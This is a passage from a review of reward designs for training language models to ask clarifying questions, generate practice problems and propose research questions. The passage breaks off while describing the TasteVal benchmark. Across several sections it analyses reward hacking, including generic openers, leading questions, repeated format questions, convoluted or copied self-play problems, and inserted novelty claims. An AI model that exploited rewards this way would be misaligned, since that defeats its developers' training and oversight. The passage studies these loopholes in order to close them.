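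A second theorem gives the minimum information a model needs to succeed. To pick the right one of five equally likely days 90% of the time, a model must gain at least 1.15 nats in total. Reaching that minimum doesn't guarantee success, because the replies may change the model's actions in ways that don't help the user.

#### Results and generic openers

InfoPO had a higher average than UserRL's method across 13 scores for travel planning, programming, customer service and other tasks. The averages were 0.455 versus 0.395 with Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.481 versus 0.416 with Qwen3-4B. When the researchers removed the outcome reward and rewarded only information, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.319, slightly below its 0.326 before training.

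A model could exploit InfoPO's reward with a generic opener such as "Could you tell me more?" A long reply on any subject might change its next action a great deal. To check for this, Kong and colleagues looked at the 10% of turns with the highest information reward. They counted generic openers and targeted questions, such as a request for an order number:

| Measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
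|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the highest-rewarded turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic openers among the highest-rewarded turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic openers received higher rewards on average than targeted questions, and conversations grew longer. The gate clearly helps, but it controls only how much the information reward counts and doesn't correct what that reward measures.

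Leading questions could exploit the same weakness. If an agent has already chosen a flight and asks, "Shall I book it now?", a "yes" makes the booking far more likely and so earns a high reward, even if the agent has learned nothing about what the user wants. The researchers didn't test for this. Asking this makes sense before an expensive purchase, but a model could learn to ask for approval at every step.

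### A rise in the probability of the correct answer

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduced CIGAsk, which checks whether the user's reply to a clarifying question makes the correct answer more likely. CIGAsk was trained mainly on PACIFIC, a set of questions about company finances. In one example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A useful clarifying question would be which year the user means.

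The reward for a question uses a frozen copy of the model, which stays the same throughout training:

information reward = log(probability of the correct answer with the user's reply ÷ probability without it)

The program limits this figure to between −0.5 and 2 nats and multiplies it by 0.3. The model also earns up to 1 point for its final answer, depending on how many words that answer shares with the correct one.

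The information reward can't teach a model to start asking, because it applies only to questions the model has already asked. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus that depends on whether human annotators marked the request as ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The researchers chose 0 rather than +0.3 for the last case so that a model couldn't collect a bonus just for not asking. This also encourages the model to ask more often. If it estimates a probability a that the request is ambiguous, the expected bonus is 0.3 × (3a − 1) higher for asking than for not asking, so the bonus favours asking whenever a is above one-third. With +0.3 in the last case, the threshold would have been one-half.

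#### When the trained model asks

After training, Qwen2.5-7B asked clarifying questions for 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. At that share, roughly 61% of the model's questions would be about requests that were already clear.

Li and colleagues trained other versions to see what each reward contributed. The answer scores below run from 0 to 1:

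| Version | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| No ambiguity bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| No information reward | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| Information reward from the current model | 23.3% | 9.8% | 0.607 | 0.359 |

The bonus mostly determined whether the model asked, while the information reward made its questions more useful. The version with neither directly tests an outcome reward when a user is available to reply. It asked clarifying questions about 8.7% of ambiguous requests, up from none before this stage of training. The outcome reward didn't suppress asking in this case, but it taught the model to ask only rarely.

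The model built on Qwen may also ask more than it needs to. Gemma-2-9B, trained with the same method, asked questions for 81.3% of ambiguous requests but only 3.1% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774. Berant and colleagues also used Gemma-2-9B and reported an answer score of 0.726, with questions for 42.9% of ambiguous requests and 20.6% of clear ones. The two teams tested their models differently, and how often Berant and colleagues' model asks should also depend on the penalty stated to it.

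#### Drifting rewards

For the last row of the table, the researchers calculated the information reward with the model being trained instead of the frozen copy, so the reward for the same question and reply changed as the model changed. This version did worse than using no information reward. InfoPO also calculates its reward with the changing model, but it measures a different quantity and did well on its own tasks, so this result may not apply to InfoPO.

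These comparisons come from single training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. For instance, the model asked about 87.3% of ambiguous requests when the bonus was 0.3, but 78.9% when it was 0.5. A larger reward for asking should not normally make the model ask less, so chance may explain part of the drop.

#### Leading questions and false replies

CIGAsk partly protects against leading questions. Both calculations give the frozen model the agent's question, but only one includes the user's reply. If the agent asks, "Do you mean 2019?", the question already points the frozen model towards the 2019 figure. A "yes" then adds less than the reply "2019" would if the agent had asked which year the user meant.

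The simulated user, GPT-4o, has instructions that block other shortcuts. It must not reveal any figures from the table, must answer only what the agent asks, and must ask for a more specific question if the agent's is vague. Some questions still failed, sometimes because the model also wrote an imagined reply and sometimes because it only restated the request. The reward deducts 0.3 for malformed questions. Removing the ambiguity bonus roughly doubled the share of questions that failed.

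The quality of the simulated user also matters. When the researchers used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, instead of GPT-4o to simulate the user, the trained model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. They checked eight of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, and only one matched the user's intended meaning. The larger Qwen2.5-7B got all eight right and worked almost as well as GPT-4o.

### The same dialogue under all three rewards

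Suppose a user wants to fly to London next Thursday but says only "next week". The agent first asks whether there is anything else it should know. The user mentions a guitar, and the agent looks up the airlines' rules on musical instruments. It then asks which day she wants to leave. She says "Thursday", and it searches for Thursday flights.

For AR-BED, the hidden fact is the day, and the five weekdays are equally likely at the start. For InfoPO, suppose each action is ten words long. The reply about the guitar raises the probability of looking up the rules from 1% to 60%, and the reply about the day raises the probability of searching for Thursday from 2% to 90%. For CIGAsk, the correct answer is Thursday. The frozen model gives it a probability of 20% until the user names the day, and 90% afterwards. Before any weighting, the rewards in nats are:

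| Question | AR-BED | InfoPO | CIGAsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there anything else I should know? | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Which day do you want to leave? | 1.61 | 0.38 | 1.50 |

AR-BED and CIGAsk reward only the question about the day, while InfoPO rewards both questions about equally. If the guitar doesn't affect the booking, InfoPO has rewarded an irrelevant question. But if some airlines refuse guitars in the cabin, the guitar question was valuable, and AR-BED doesn't reward it because its list contains only days. CIGAsk would reward it if the correct answer named a suitable flight instead of just a day. CIGAsk also adds its 0.3 bonus once for the whole conversation, because the request was ambiguous and the agent asked a question.

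If the agent then enters the date in the wrong format and the booking fails, all three methods still reward the question about the day, whereas an outcome reward alone would not.

### Hidden sentences and experts' questions

Other rewards compare a question with written evidence of what the model needed to know. The training methods developed with VagueBench, AskBench and HiL-Bench use details the designers removed or gaps they planted. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, use a simpler version for professional writing tasks. They show the model the goal and the facts but hide the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document. A question earns 1 if a simulated user would need any of the hidden sentences to answer it, and 0 otherwise.

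The trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked up to five questions, and GPT-4o then wrote the document. The documents met 65% of the requirements on average, compared with 50% when the untrained model asked the questions. A copy that learned by imitating artificial conversations reached 46%. Human raters also preferred the trained model's questions.

This reward has two loopholes. The hidden text always includes the requirements for the document, so "What format do you want?" should earn the reward on almost every task. The formula also counts sentences that earlier questions already uncovered, so the model can earn the reward again by asking about the same thing. The better documents suggest that the model learned more than these tricks, but rewarding only newly uncovered sentences would be safer.

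#### Learning from pharmacists

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, avoid simulated users by learning from records of real conversations. They used 2,000 dialogues between pharmacists and patients. At each point in a dialogue, a language model lists the important information that the pharmacist went on to obtain. The model in training then proposes a question and decides whether to continue or stop. The question scores 1 if it targets something on the list, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside a small term for format and length,

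reward = (1 if the decision to continue or stop is right, otherwise 0) × (1 + weight × question score)

A good question at the wrong time therefore gets no reward. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B's share of precisely targeted questions rose from 13% to 41%. It correctly stopped asking in 93% of cases where the pharmacist had everything needed, up from 16%. When the researchers removed the part of the reward for stopping, it did so only 2% of the time.

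Because the list includes everything the pharmacist learned later, the model can ask in a different order without losing the reward. But it can also learn to ask whatever pharmacists often ask. Many pharmacists check for pregnancy before recommending a medicine, so a model could earn points by asking every patient about it. Wei and colleagues try to keep such general items off the list. This prevents the model from learning to ask everyone, but it also removes the reward for asking patients for whom pregnancy would make a medicine unsafe.

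Alibaba put a larger model trained this way into an online service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. In a four-week trial, 88% of the model's questions met the company's standard for a good question. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in past records from a similar service staffed by people. Wei and colleagues describe the model as superior to human experts in one passage and comparable to them in another. The purchase figure supports neither description, because it measures sales rather than whether patients got the right medicine, and other changes could explain the difference from past records.

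In *Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an LLM judge scores each turn of a simulated consultation on eight qualities, including safety, empathy and how well the questions gather information. Adding up the scores would let a kind tone make up for dangerous advice, so an unsafe turn earns −1 whatever its other scores, and a turn with a serious error in reasoning or medical fact earns −0.75. The model gets a separate reward at the end for the right diagnosis.

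### A four-part score for software questions

For programming tasks, the most direct reward would be whether an agent can fix the problem after receiving the answers, but running an agent for every set of questions would take too much compute during training. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead studied which questions lead to successful fixes and turned the findings into a score. Their model, CLARITI, reads an incomplete bug report and asks all its questions at once before another model starts work.

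They first removed different kinds of information from fault reports and had an agent attempt 700 of the shortened versions. Its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% for the full reports. In a statistical analysis, details of the error, such as a message showing where the program crashed, had the strongest link to success, but the margins of error overlapped, so the ranking is uncertain.

CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores, and each guards against a way of exploiting the others:

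| Score | What it measures | What a model could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | The share of questions that the report doesn't already answer | Ask for an error code that the report gives |
| Diversity | The share of questions that aren't similar to one another or to questions about other reports | Reuse the same template for every fault |
| Answerability | The share of questions that the full report can answer | Ask about internal workings that a user can't see |
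| Relevance | The average importance of the information requested | Ask easy questions that don't help with the fix |

If too many questions are redundant, the model gets no credit for the later scores. Without this rule, it could do well on answerability by asking for facts it already had.

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports. GPT-5 played the user, and the same programming agent attempted every fix:

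| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Share the full report could answer | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 38.2% | 24.2% |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 2.5 | 34.1% | 24.4% |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 2.2 | 39.0% | 32.0% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 36.9% | 35.6% |

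CLARITI fixed about as many faults as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It asked about details of the error in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. When one bug report described unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, while GPT-5 asked about software versions and configuration files.

The answerability score seems to have kept CLARITI's questions from becoming less answerable as the model learned to ask more, but it didn't make them more answerable than they were before reinforcement learning. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't report results without the non-redundancy or diversity scores, so the value of those two scores is less certain.

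CLARITI is unlikely to have merely learned how to get high scores from the Qwen model that graded it during training, because the final test required the fix to pass the software's own tests. Its reward still defines answerable questions narrowly, as those the full report can answer. A real user can often run a command and send back the result, but the reward treats asking for that result as a mistake if the report doesn't include it.

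## Questions valued for what a learner gains from them

The value of a practice question depends on what the learner can do afterwards, not on obtaining a missing fact, as it does for a clarifying question. To measure this value, a researcher needs a learner, a test, and a comparison between learning with and without the question.

### Exam scores as a measure

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, made this comparison with simulated students. In their method, QUEST, the small OpenAI model GPT-4o mini plays every role. It writes one question for each section of a textbook chapter, and a second copy answers the questions. A third copy, the student, takes the exam at the end of the chapter. It sees only the questions and answers, not the chapter, and has instructions to say "I don't know" about anything they don't cover. A fourth copy grades the exam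 out of 100. Then

value of a question = ½ × (score with only this question − score with no study material) + ½ × (score with all the questions − score with all but this one)

Suppose the student scores 20 with no material, 30 after studying one question, 55 after studying all the questions, and 53 after studying all but that one. The question adds 10 points alone and 2 points to the rest, so its value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. The formula uses both gains because questions overlap. If two questions teach the same point, removing either one doesn't lower the score, even though each is useful alone.

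Lee and colleagues kept the questions whose value passed a threshold and trained the question writer to imitate them. They used 20 chapters from each of five subjects for training and five for testing:

| What the student studied | Microbiology | Chemistry | Economics | Sociology | US history | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8 | 9.2 | 0.3 | 61.2 | 3.2 | 23.9 |
| Questions from an untrained writer that reasons first | 61.4 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 61.1 | 18.6 | 46.5 |
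| Questions from a writer trained to imitate the exams | 65.4 | 23.9 | 46.1 | 64.2 | 20.2 | 44.0 |
| Questions from QUEST | 75.6 | 45.7 | 58.2 | 64.9 | 31.1 | 55.1 |

QUEST's average was 8.6 points above the next best method, a relative gain of 18.5%. Almost all of the gain came from microbiology, economics and history. In sociology, the student scored 61.2 without studying, so it must have relied on prior knowledge, despite being instructed not to.

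A question's value had almost no correlation with its expected information gain (−0.022) or its salience (0.097), a model's rating of how relevant the question is to the text. When the researchers used either measure to select the training questions, exam scores were lower in every subject. However, they estimated information gain crudely, by comparing the entropy of a model's word predictions before and after it saw the start of the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about information gain properly calculated over a list of possibilities.

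The value also depends on the exam. A question asking for the twelve principles of green chemistry had low salience but high value because the list happened to help on the exam. Since the student can't read the chapter, QUEST credits a question with everything in its answer. A broad question with a long answer may therefore score higher than a specific one that would help a real student who can read the chapter.

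### Simulated students and real ones

Lee and colleagues asked eight volunteers to study textbook sections with three questions each: one with high value, one with high salience and one with high information gain. Over 107 comparisons, the volunteers rated the high-value questions 3.96 out of 5 for usefulness, and the other two kinds about 3. The correlation between computed value and these ratings was a moderate 0.32. The study did not measure what the volunteers learned from each question.

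*Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) measured learning in real students, who scored 89% on quizzes in data science courses when they had practice questions written by a language model and 73% when they didn't. This is good evidence that such questions can help people learn, but it doesn't show that a simulated student could pick out the best ones.

QUEST's scores also depend on which model plays the student. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o mini and studied the same questions and answers, the microbiology score rose from 62.0 to 71.0 and the chemistry score fell from 41.4 to 17.3. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a "competence paradox" in which a capable model told to act as a beginner falls back on its own reasoning and its habit of being helpful. It cites studies in which simulated students differed from real ones in how often they solved problems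 and in the mistakes they made. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that designers must specify what a simulated student knows and how it learns. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) adds a test of whether the student's misconceptions stay stable during a lesson.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained tutors with a reward for what a simulated student learns, and concluded that this reward is right but not enough by itself. Whether it favours teaching over giving answers depends on how the researchers measure learning. If the test repeated the problem under discussion, for example, a tutor could earn the reward by giving away the answer. The paper also warns that a tutor trained on one unchanging student may adapt to that student's particular failings.

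### One model sets problems and another solves them

These doubts matter less when the aim is to improve a language model, because the model is then the real learner. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, had a model train on problems it wrote itself. Given only a topic, such as algebra word problems, the model acts as a proposer and writes a problem. It then acts as a solver and attempts the problem four times. There is no answer key, so the most common answer counts as correct:

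solver's reward = 1 if its answer matches the most common answer, otherwise 0

proposer's reward = 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, otherwise 0

A problem is too easy if all four answers agree and too hard if all four differ. In programming, the proposer also writes five tests for the solver's program. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if the program passes some but not all of them.

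The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and used its programming version for the last column:

| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Reward only for putting answers in the right format | 82.6% | 55.3% | – |
| Both roles, but the proposer never learns | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Both roles learn | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

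On linear equations, the format reward alone produced 11 of the 16 points gained. Rewarding the proposer for its problems added only 1.4 points in multiplication and 3.7 on equations, though it accounted for most of the smaller gain in programming. Much of the benefit therefore came from practice, even when the proposer never improved. The results after training are also slightly inflated, because the researchers report each run's best test score.

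### Why middling difficulty earns the most

The proposer's reward in this system is the same for a problem that is almost too easy and one that is almost too hard. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a finer scale and trained two separate models, a Challenger that sets problems and a Solver. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and p is the share of its answers that match the most common one:

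Challenger's reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead used 1 − p for any problem that the solver gets right in some but not all attempts. Its tasks are built from Python programs, so running the program checks each answer, and p is the true success rate.

| p | R-Zero's formula | Absolute Zero's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No reward |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
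| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0 | No reward |

Both formulas give no reward at success rates of 0% and 100%, because GRPO provides no training signal when all the attempts earn the same reward. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that most existing training methods share this limit. The variance of the solver's scores is p × (1 − p), where p is its success rate, so the variance is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Huang and colleagues justify their formula with a proof that a higher variance guarantees the solver more room to improve. The proof doesn't establish that practising a given problem will bring that improvement, or that 50% is the best target in practice. *OpenSIR* (2025) got its best results at a success rate of about 70%.

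Absolute Zero's formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver hardly ever gets right. *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that using 1 − p as the reward, where p is the solver's success rate, without the exception for unsolved problems favors impossible problems and makes training unstable. The paper uses a bell-shaped reward instead.

R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven maths tests from 42.6 to 49.9. Practice on problems from an untrained Challenger raised it to 45.0. For the larger Qwen3-8B, R-Zero raised the average from 48.6 to 53.7, but practice on an untrained Challenger's problems alone raised it to 52.1.

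### When a problem only looks usefully hard

Suppose R-Zero's Challenger writes, "A train leaves at noon and arrives in the evening. How long is the journey?" If five of the Solver's ten answers are "six hours" and the others vary, the problem earns the full reward because half the answers agree, even though it doesn't give enough information to be answered. Before training the Solver, R-Zero keeps only problems on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. This filter removes many badly posed problems but would keep the one about the train. Without it, the model's average score on general reasoning tests fell by 4.5 points.

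When a program can check whether a problem makes sense, the designer can withhold the reward from problems that don't. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) multiplies its reward by a validity score, so an invalid problem earns zero however informative it looks.

Majority voting can also treat a wrong answer as correct. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the proposer asks for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver rounds 3.69 down to 3 and answers 235, but the correct result is about 235.69. If most of the solver's attempts made the same mistake, training would reinforce it. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't correct an error the model makes consistently.

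In R-Zero, the share of majority answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the problems became harder. The 4-billion-parameter model got worse after the third round, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse after the first. Wrong answers can't fully explain these declines. In a separate check by Google's Gemini, 71% of the small model's majority answers were still correct when it began to decline, while the larger model was still improving when only 49% of its answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety or amplify its biases.

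A proposer that finds one highly rewarded problem can also keep rewording it. R-Zero groups similarly worded problems in each batch and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for its problems. Removing this penalty lowered the maths average by 3.3 points. The later system in *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps both the penalty and the reward formula. But *R-Diverse* (2026) found that differently worded problems could still exercise the same skill, and that old types of problem returned in later batches. It adds a memory of earlier problems and measures variety by the skills that each problem requires.

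A problem can be valid, solvable and new and still be hard only because it is convoluted. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) reports this in long training runs on theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When the reward depended only on difficulty, over 80% of the generated theorems eventually had conclusions that joined several statements with "or". The researchers added a third model, the Guide, which scores each theorem for clarity and for relevance to a target theorem that the solver can't yet prove. Multiplying the reward by this score kept such conclusions close to their usual frequency.

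After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model proved in four attempts at each. The small model had far more attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning on the same model is a fairer comparison. The researchers estimate that their method would eventually solve 7% more theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after reading generated theorems and noting their flaws, so the Guide could miss a kind of flaw they hadn't seen.

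### Measuring whether the problem helped

Two problems with the same success rate can teach very different amounts. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, therefore returned to QUEST's principle of measuring the learner before and after, but with a student that really trains. Their system, SOAR, has a teacher model write sets of 64 problems with answers. Copies of the student train briefly on each set and then attempt real competition problems from a collection that the original model had failed 128 times out of 128. The teacher never sees those problems. Its reward is

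student's accuracy after training on the set − student's accuracy before

A student trained only on the hard problems solved 9.6% of new problems from one collection at least once in 32 attempts. Adding SOAR's problems to its training raised this by 9.3 percentage points. Problems from the three teachers rewarded for middling difficulty helped less, and students learned little or nothing from one of those teachers' problems. By one measure of variety, 128 problems from these teachers contained about 11 distinct ideas, compared with 32 to 35 for SOAR's teachers.

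Only 33% of SOAR's problems came with a fully correct solution, compared with 55% for the teachers rewarded for difficulty. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that clear, varied problems matter more than correct answers for a student that is stuck. They tested only a 3-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of its problems at the start, so wrong answers may do more harm to a model that already solves most of its problems.

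Training copies of the student for every reward takes a lot of computation. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the benefit instead. It calculates the direction in which a new problem would shift the solver's internal settings and compares it with the direction for a set of reference problems. The closer the match, the higher the reward. A full run took 95 hours of processor time, while a run of SOAR with a tenth as many steps took 109 hours.

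With 32 maths problems as the reference, CompassPlay beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 percentage points on programming tests and 2.7 on maths tests, although the maths results varied a good deal between runs. Absolute Zero's reward did no better on the maths tests (47.7%) than leaving the proposer unrewarded (48.0%).

The proposer can also exploit the estimate by copying. In a version for theorems, it could see the reference theorem, and after 75 rounds, 96% of the problems eligible for a reward were near-copies of that theorem. Reducing the reward for wording shared with the reference suppressed the copying.

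## Research questions: judging and rewarding what is worth investigating

A training run can show within hours whether a practice problem helped a model, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was worth investigating. Evaluators therefore have to rely on earlier evidence, such as experts' opinions or initial results, or use questions that people asked years ago.

The qualities that make a research question good can also conflict. "How can we cure Alzheimer's disease?" is important, but people have asked it for decades and no single project could answer it. Whether an existing drug works slightly better at a higher dose is easy to test but may matter little. A question nobody has pursued may be an opportunity, or researchers may have considered it and seen that it leads nowhere.

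Studies also differ in what they grade. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, distinguish between gaps in the literature, research questions that open those gaps to investigation, and ideas, which are proposed methods for answering the questions. Most studies grade ideas, so their scores combine the choice of a question with the plan for answering it.

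### Ratings by experts and language models

In the best-known human study, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from people with ideas from an AI system. All the ideas were about prompting, the wording of instructions to language models. The study, as described in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), involved 104 researchers and 49 ideas in each of three groups: human ideas, AI ideas selected by a program, and AI ideas selected by a person. Raters didn't know the source of each idea, and all the ideas were in the same writing style. They scored the AI ideas higher for novelty, but feasibility scores didn't differ significantly.

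Each person contributed one idea, whereas the AI system generated many and submitted only the most promising. The same team later carried out ideas from both sources, and *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI ideas' early advantage then narrowed. The first ratings had measured how promising the ideas looked on paper.

Another test, MLRC-Bench, had AI agents develop new methods for seven machine learning competitions. Ratings of the methods' novelty barely correlated (−0.06) with how well the methods worked, so a reward for novelty wouldn't lead a model towards methods that work. Zhang and colleagues point out that the novelty ratings could still be right, because a new method can fail.

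Language models' ratings are even less trustworthy. In June 2026, Sinhahajari and colleagues introduced RQ-Bench, which contains 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers. For each paper, language models identified the earlier work that inspired it and the gaps it addressed, then wrote out the question it pursued. The models being tested received only the earlier work and wrote five questions of their own. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, for addressing a gap and for not being obvious.

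The judges gave the best of GPT-5.5's five questions an average of 2.79 for originality and 2.08 for non-obviousness, compared with 2.03 and 1.55 for the papers' questions. Part of this advantage comes from taking the best of five. If all six questions were equally good and there were no ties, one of the model's five would come first five times out of six.

Two experts then compared GPT-5.5's best question with the paper's question in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. They judged only which question was less obvious:

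| Evaluator | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Chose the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Both experts preferred the papers' questions overall, while both LLM judges preferred GPT-5.5's. The experts agreed in 60% of cases, compared with about 49% expected by chance given their overall preferences, so their shared preference is more informative than their verdict on any single question.

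The comparison may also be biased in favor of the papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues chose highly cited papers, and the language model that wrote out the papers' questions had access to the finished work. A question worded with the solution in mind may include an insight that the researchers reached only late in the project.

The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and tied to a single earlier paper. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate this flaw from 0 to 3, with higher scores for narrower questions. GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35 and the papers' questions 0.47. The judge could detect the flaw but hadn't penalized it when rating novelty. A program that measured similarity in meaning did not detect it, because the papers' questions were closer to the earlier work than the generated ones were.

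A model trained on such a judge's novelty scores could learn to write "no previous study has examined whether" in front of a minor variation on a known experiment. Showing the judge relevant earlier papers may help. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that does this. In a small test, it matched experts' labels on 81% of 32 ideas.

### Agreement with what researchers did next

A test can compare AI proposals with the research that people went on to do, instead of asking for opinions. IdeaTaste, which Zhong and colleagues released in November 2026, gave AI agents the literature through 2025 in four areas of computer science, including code generation. Agents built on six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026.

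A language model summarised each proposal and paper in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each 2026 paper, another model checked whether any of the five most similar proposals matched each part. Then

match for a paper = total weight of its matched parts ÷ total weight of all five parts

weight of a part = log₂(1 ÷ share of 2026 papers that match a similar 2026 paper on that part)

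Parts that papers rarely share get a higher weight. In machine learning systems, one of the four areas, 42.6% of the papers shared a motivation with a similar paper, but only 4.0% shared an approach. Matching the approach therefore counts for 4.65 bits and matching the motivation for 1.23.

When Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another, the papers scored only about 12%, so even people in the same field rarely pursue the same idea. The agents averaged 18% of that level. They came somewhat closer, at 26%, on a separate measure of whether they cited the same earlier work. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals raised the scores only a little.

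Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach. But the agents also fell well short in the problems they proposed, which are the part of a proposal closest to a research question. Among the 2026 papers on machine learning systems, 28.3% shared a problem with a similar paper. When each agent had an assigned topic, proposals by Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched 10.0% of the papers' problems, and those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched 1.8%.

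#### Quality or conformity

A low match could mean that the agents chose worse questions or merely different ones. To find out, the researchers had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which were which. The table compares their overall ratings with idea matching. The matching figures are averages over the four areas for agents that could read one another's earlier proposals:

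| Source | Idea matching | Overall rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 12.3% | 49.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |

Among the six models, those that matched the community more closely generally got lower ratings. A developer who chose a model by its match score would have picked the one that reviewers liked least. The reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, so the exact order is uncertain.

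Zhong and colleagues instead infer that proposals with no counterpart among the papers were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities, because they scored 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for proposals with a counterpart. But the two groups' overall ratings were almost the same, at 37.9 for unmatched proposals and 39.2 for matched ones. Papers that no AI proposal matched also scored slightly higher for expected success than papers with a match. Reviewers' opinions of AI may have influenced the scores too, since they labelled the proposal as AI-written in 86% of their reviews of proposals.

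Matching proposals to real papers seems to measure conformity more than quality. It can also miss the most valuable questions, because a question that opens a new field may have no counterpart for years. Used as a reward, it would favour fashionable problems. A set of proposals could also score well when no single proposal resembles a real paper as a whole, because one can match a paper's problem and another its approach.

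#### Looking for what the community would miss

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, reverse this yardstick and search for sensible directions that current researchers are unlikely to propose. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring building blocks, such as particular training techniques. One model estimates how plausibly a set of blocks would appear together in a paper. Another estimates how close the set is to the past work of any group of authors. The researchers scored all 3.35 million combinations of three blocks with

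score = 0.3 × coherence + 0.7 × distance from existing authors

after putting both quantities on the same scale. The distance needs the coherence term beside it, because a nonsensical combination is also one that nobody would propose.

A language model turned the 300 best combinations into short research ideas. These were more varied than ideas from combinations that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro selected, and their average human rating matched that of the best alternative. To check the scores against real research, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system with data from before 2025. Combinations that appeared in 2025 papers then ranked in the top 1% about 36 times as often as chance would predict. This supports the coherence score, but it can't show whether untried combinations are any good.

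### Results under a fixed budget

A more direct measure is what a series of experiments achieves. An experiment is a question that takes computing time to answer, so a researcher with good taste should need less of it to reach a given result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests this with eight unpublished tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The problem and scoring method are fixed, and the system under test chooses the experiments.

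To separate the choice of experiments from programming skill, the system describes each experiment in words and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The system reads the results and chooses the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI research. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same programming model and the same budget. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison:

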